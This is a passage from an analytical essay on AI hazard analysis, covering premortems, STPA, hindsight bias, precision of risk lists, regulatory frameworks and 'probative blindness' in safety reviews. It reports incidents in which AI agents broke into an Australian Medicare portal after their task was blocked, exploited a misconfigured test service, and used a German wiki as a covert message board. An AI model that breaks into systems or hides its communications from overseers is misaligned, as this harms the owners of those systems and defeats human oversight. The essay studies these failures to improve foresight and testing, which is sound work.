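| OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, September 2024 | When a hacking exercise was broken, the model used a misconfigured service on the test network to get the answer. | Other agents and outside companies |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | A model with "Critical" abilities needs safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it. | Development safeguards for models below that level |
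| Mylius's STPA analysis, 2025 | An agent uses files to carry plans between tasks. | Other agents finding and using the files |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Loss of control and offensive hacking are risks that developers must assess. | How either might happen |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | Some internal models could cause harm by circumventing oversight. | Which models, and how |

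Whether anybody predicted the incident depends on how specific a prediction has to be. "Loss of control", like "the agent makes mistakes", is too vague to test. The system card is much more useful because an engineer could turn it into a test by giving an agent an impossible task and seeing what it tries next. A team that had read both the card and Mylius's scenario, and imagined a thousand agents instead of one, might have foreseen most of the incident except the motive.

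OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* names hacking as a hazard but requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes Astra as the first model to receive that rating for hacking. None of the models in the July incident therefore had it, and the requirement did not cover them. The July agents also pooled their discoveries, which may have let them do things that an assessment of a single agent would not reveal.

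The framework also concentrates authority at release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff advised on whether a test of an unreleased model should continue.

### The Medicare portal and a German wiki

On 19 June, eight days before that alert, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it got into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

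Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the breach occurred during training on an internal model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A release review would have come too late to prevent this incident or the one at Hugging Face.

OpenAI had probably identified this failure but not tested for it. It knew from the o1 case that a model might exploit a weakness when its task was blocked. To test this, a team could build a dummy government website, put the answer to a research question behind a barrier, and see whether the agent stops there. Unless OpenAI had already run a similar test, the breach belongs in the third row of the shop's table.

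Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could also have tested for its own failure. Its security staff began checking OpenAI's report on a Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday with help from their penetration testers, who might have found it earlier if they had been asked to look.

The response was slower. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August but did not notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for public tip-offs. One story in the shop's premortem was about an inbox that two departments each thought the other was reading, a problem a manager could think of without knowing anything about language models.

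A third case shows that outsiders can have the evidence first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. About half of their account names referred to OpenAI. The wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, so they had seen signs of the problem before the attack on Hugging Face, though they may have taken the pages for spam. Even so, a company whose agents use the internet could publish an address for reporting such activity and make sure that someone reads the reports.

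The best example of a hazard that apparently nobody had listed is the lack of bioweapon filters on the platforms where contractors chatted with Anthropic's models. The company's February risk report did not consider this gap.

These four cases can't show how common each stage is. Investigators can find early traces of a failure only if somebody noticed it, and they search hardest after serious harm.

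### Hindsight and the predictions that never came true

Anyone who reads the June alert today knows what happened in July, which makes the alert look more alarming. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the fault-tree experiments, measured this effect. He gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Some readers did not learn which one had occurred. The rest were in separate groups, and each group read that a different outcome had occurred. Everyone estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the events in the account.

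| Outcome | Estimate by people who did not know the ending | Estimate by people told that this was the ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who thought an outcome had happened judged it more likely than other people did, and this was true of every outcome. They also judged the details that fit that outcome to be more relevant. The effect persisted in a second experiment, where Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, so telling an incident reviewer to ignore what happened next is not enough to prevent it.

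OpenAI made a similar allowance when it wrote that, looking back, it could have acted sooner on some of the early signs. The bias probably matters less for the June alert than for vaguer warnings, because responders had already traced the activity to an improvised message board. To find out how strong the warning looked at the time, a company could remove the names and dates from the file as it stood on 27 June, mix it with the files of nine alerts that led nowhere, and ask engineers from elsewhere which runs they would stop.

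Those nine other alerts matter because a fair count must include predictions that did not come true. In August 2024, researchers at MIT published a repository of 777 AI risks extracted from 43 earlier classifications. The list is so long, and some of its entries so broad, that almost any incident will match something. A critic who counts only the matches will find excellent recall but won't learn the list's precision, which is the share of its predictions that came true.

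OpenAI gave a warning of this kind in February 2019, when it held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model, partly for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. When it released the model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have helped, or the fear may have been exaggerated for a model of that ability. A fair count would include this prediction, with its outcome marked as ambiguous.

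A warning can have low precision and still deserve action. Suppose a company receives 50 alerts a year as serious as the one in June, and only one of them precedes a break-in. A rule that stops the run every time would be right 2% of the time. If each stop pauses one run for one day, the company loses 50 run-days a year. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs, so the rule could easily have been less disruptive than the incident.

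### What laws and company frameworks require

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models compile a list of possible risks, drawing on information about similar models, serious incidents and near misses. They must also assess four risks in every case: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, they develop scenarios of how it could cause harm. The code suggests sources of information, such as literature reviews and expert panels, but does not require any particular method of hazard analysis.

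The framework from NIST, the U.S. standards institute, is also voluntary and applies to a much wider range of AI systems. In the part called "Map", organisations describe the context in which a system will operate and estimate the likelihood and size of its possible effects. Under the framework, they should draw on past uses, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team, but they can choose their own method.

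Company frameworks are no more specific. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, cites the AI management standard ISO 42001 as one influence. OpenAI applies its processes to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones. Google DeepMind promised "systematic risk identification" when it revised its framework in September 2025, but did not commit to a technique such as HAZOP or STPA. This fits Mylius's finding that company frameworks describe no structured hazard analysis in detail.

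Regulators could name specific methods, since the international standard IEC 31010 already catalogues dozens of techniques, including HAZOP, FMEA and Delphi. But the evidence doesn't show that any of them finds more AI failures than capable people who write lists separately and then pool them. The research doesn't yet support a law requiring STPA either. Regulators could more easily justify requiring companies to disclose which method they used, who took part and what changed as a result.

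OpenAI has changed its rules considerably since July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety rules and had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases covered investigations of misaligned behaviour as well as technical safeguards. In November, the company introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

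The extra review before staff use improves on a single decision at release. But the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both happened during research, before a model would reach that first review. The September proposal to require safety documentation before continuing a training run is therefore more relevant to them. OpenAI can also now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. On 27 June, however, the people on call decided not to use the switch they had, so a faster one wouldn't have helped.

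### Reassurance without information

A safety assessment can do harm if it makes people more confident without giving them much information. In a 2017 paper, the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander gave the name "probative blindness" to the problem of safety work that provides assurance even though it could not have revealed that the system was unsafe.

The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, shows how this can happen. Analysts had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Many of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document what they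 already believed.

The likelihood ratio shows how little evidence such an assessment can provide. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. Before the review, the shop thinks there is an 80% chance that its agent is safe, or odds of four to one. An approval multiplies those odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, which raises the chance to 81%. If the managers feel 95% sure after reading the report, 14 of those percentage points come from its formal appearance rather than its evidence. Approval would justify 95% confidence if the reviewer still approved 95% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones.

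An assessment can also be accurate but cover the wrong system. After the July incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A study of the public product could have correctly reported that low rate even though the internal tests ran without those protections. There is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI relied on such a study in June.

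The shop can check for probative blindness by asking, before the assessment begins, which findings would delay the launch. If nobody can name one, the assessment is unlikely to affect the decision. The shop can also add a known fault to the version under review without telling the reviewer. If the reviewer approves that version, the shop has little reason to trust the reviewer's next approval.

### What written records can do, and what they cost

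Defenders of formal assessment reply that writing hazards down is useful even when the analysis is mediocre, because it creates accountability. A person named beside a risk on a list finds it harder to ignore, and others can later ask what they did about it. The Medicare case supports part of this argument. Without dated records, the Australian parliament could not have established that OpenAI waited about a month after documenting the breach before reporting it.

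Those records helped outsiders judge the response, but they did not prevent the breach. Accountability can also make companies less candid. A company that expects a lawsuit may prefer a vague entry like "misuse of tools", because a precise one would prove that it foresaw the failure. Regulators could reduce this incentive by penalising a company more for failing to look for a hazard than for recording one and explaining why it released the system anyway.

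Making the list usually takes less work than the steps that follow. The two premortems on the tablet-lending service involved six people and took nine person-hours in total, and the consequence-mapping workshops took between 7 and 12 person-hours per team. STPA can take far more. Two Google engineers spent five months on their pilot, which comes to about 800 person-hours if they worked half-time.

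Testing can take even more time. With 60 possible failures and 299 conversations for each, the shop would need 17,940 conversations. If two employees each spent two minutes reading every conversation, they would need almost 1,200 hours combined. Even if half of the failures needed only a few runs, the reading would take about 600 hours. The reading time alone could leave many of the listed failures untested.

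The shop can reduce testing by removing some of the agent's permissions. For everything else, the shop can decide in advance what happens if the testers run out of time. The entry for the courier driver might read: "The agent reveals a driver's name or route. The head of customer service is responsible for this hazard. Testers will run 299 conversations by 3 March. One disclosure stops the launch. If the test is unfinished by that date, the agent loses access to drivers' details."
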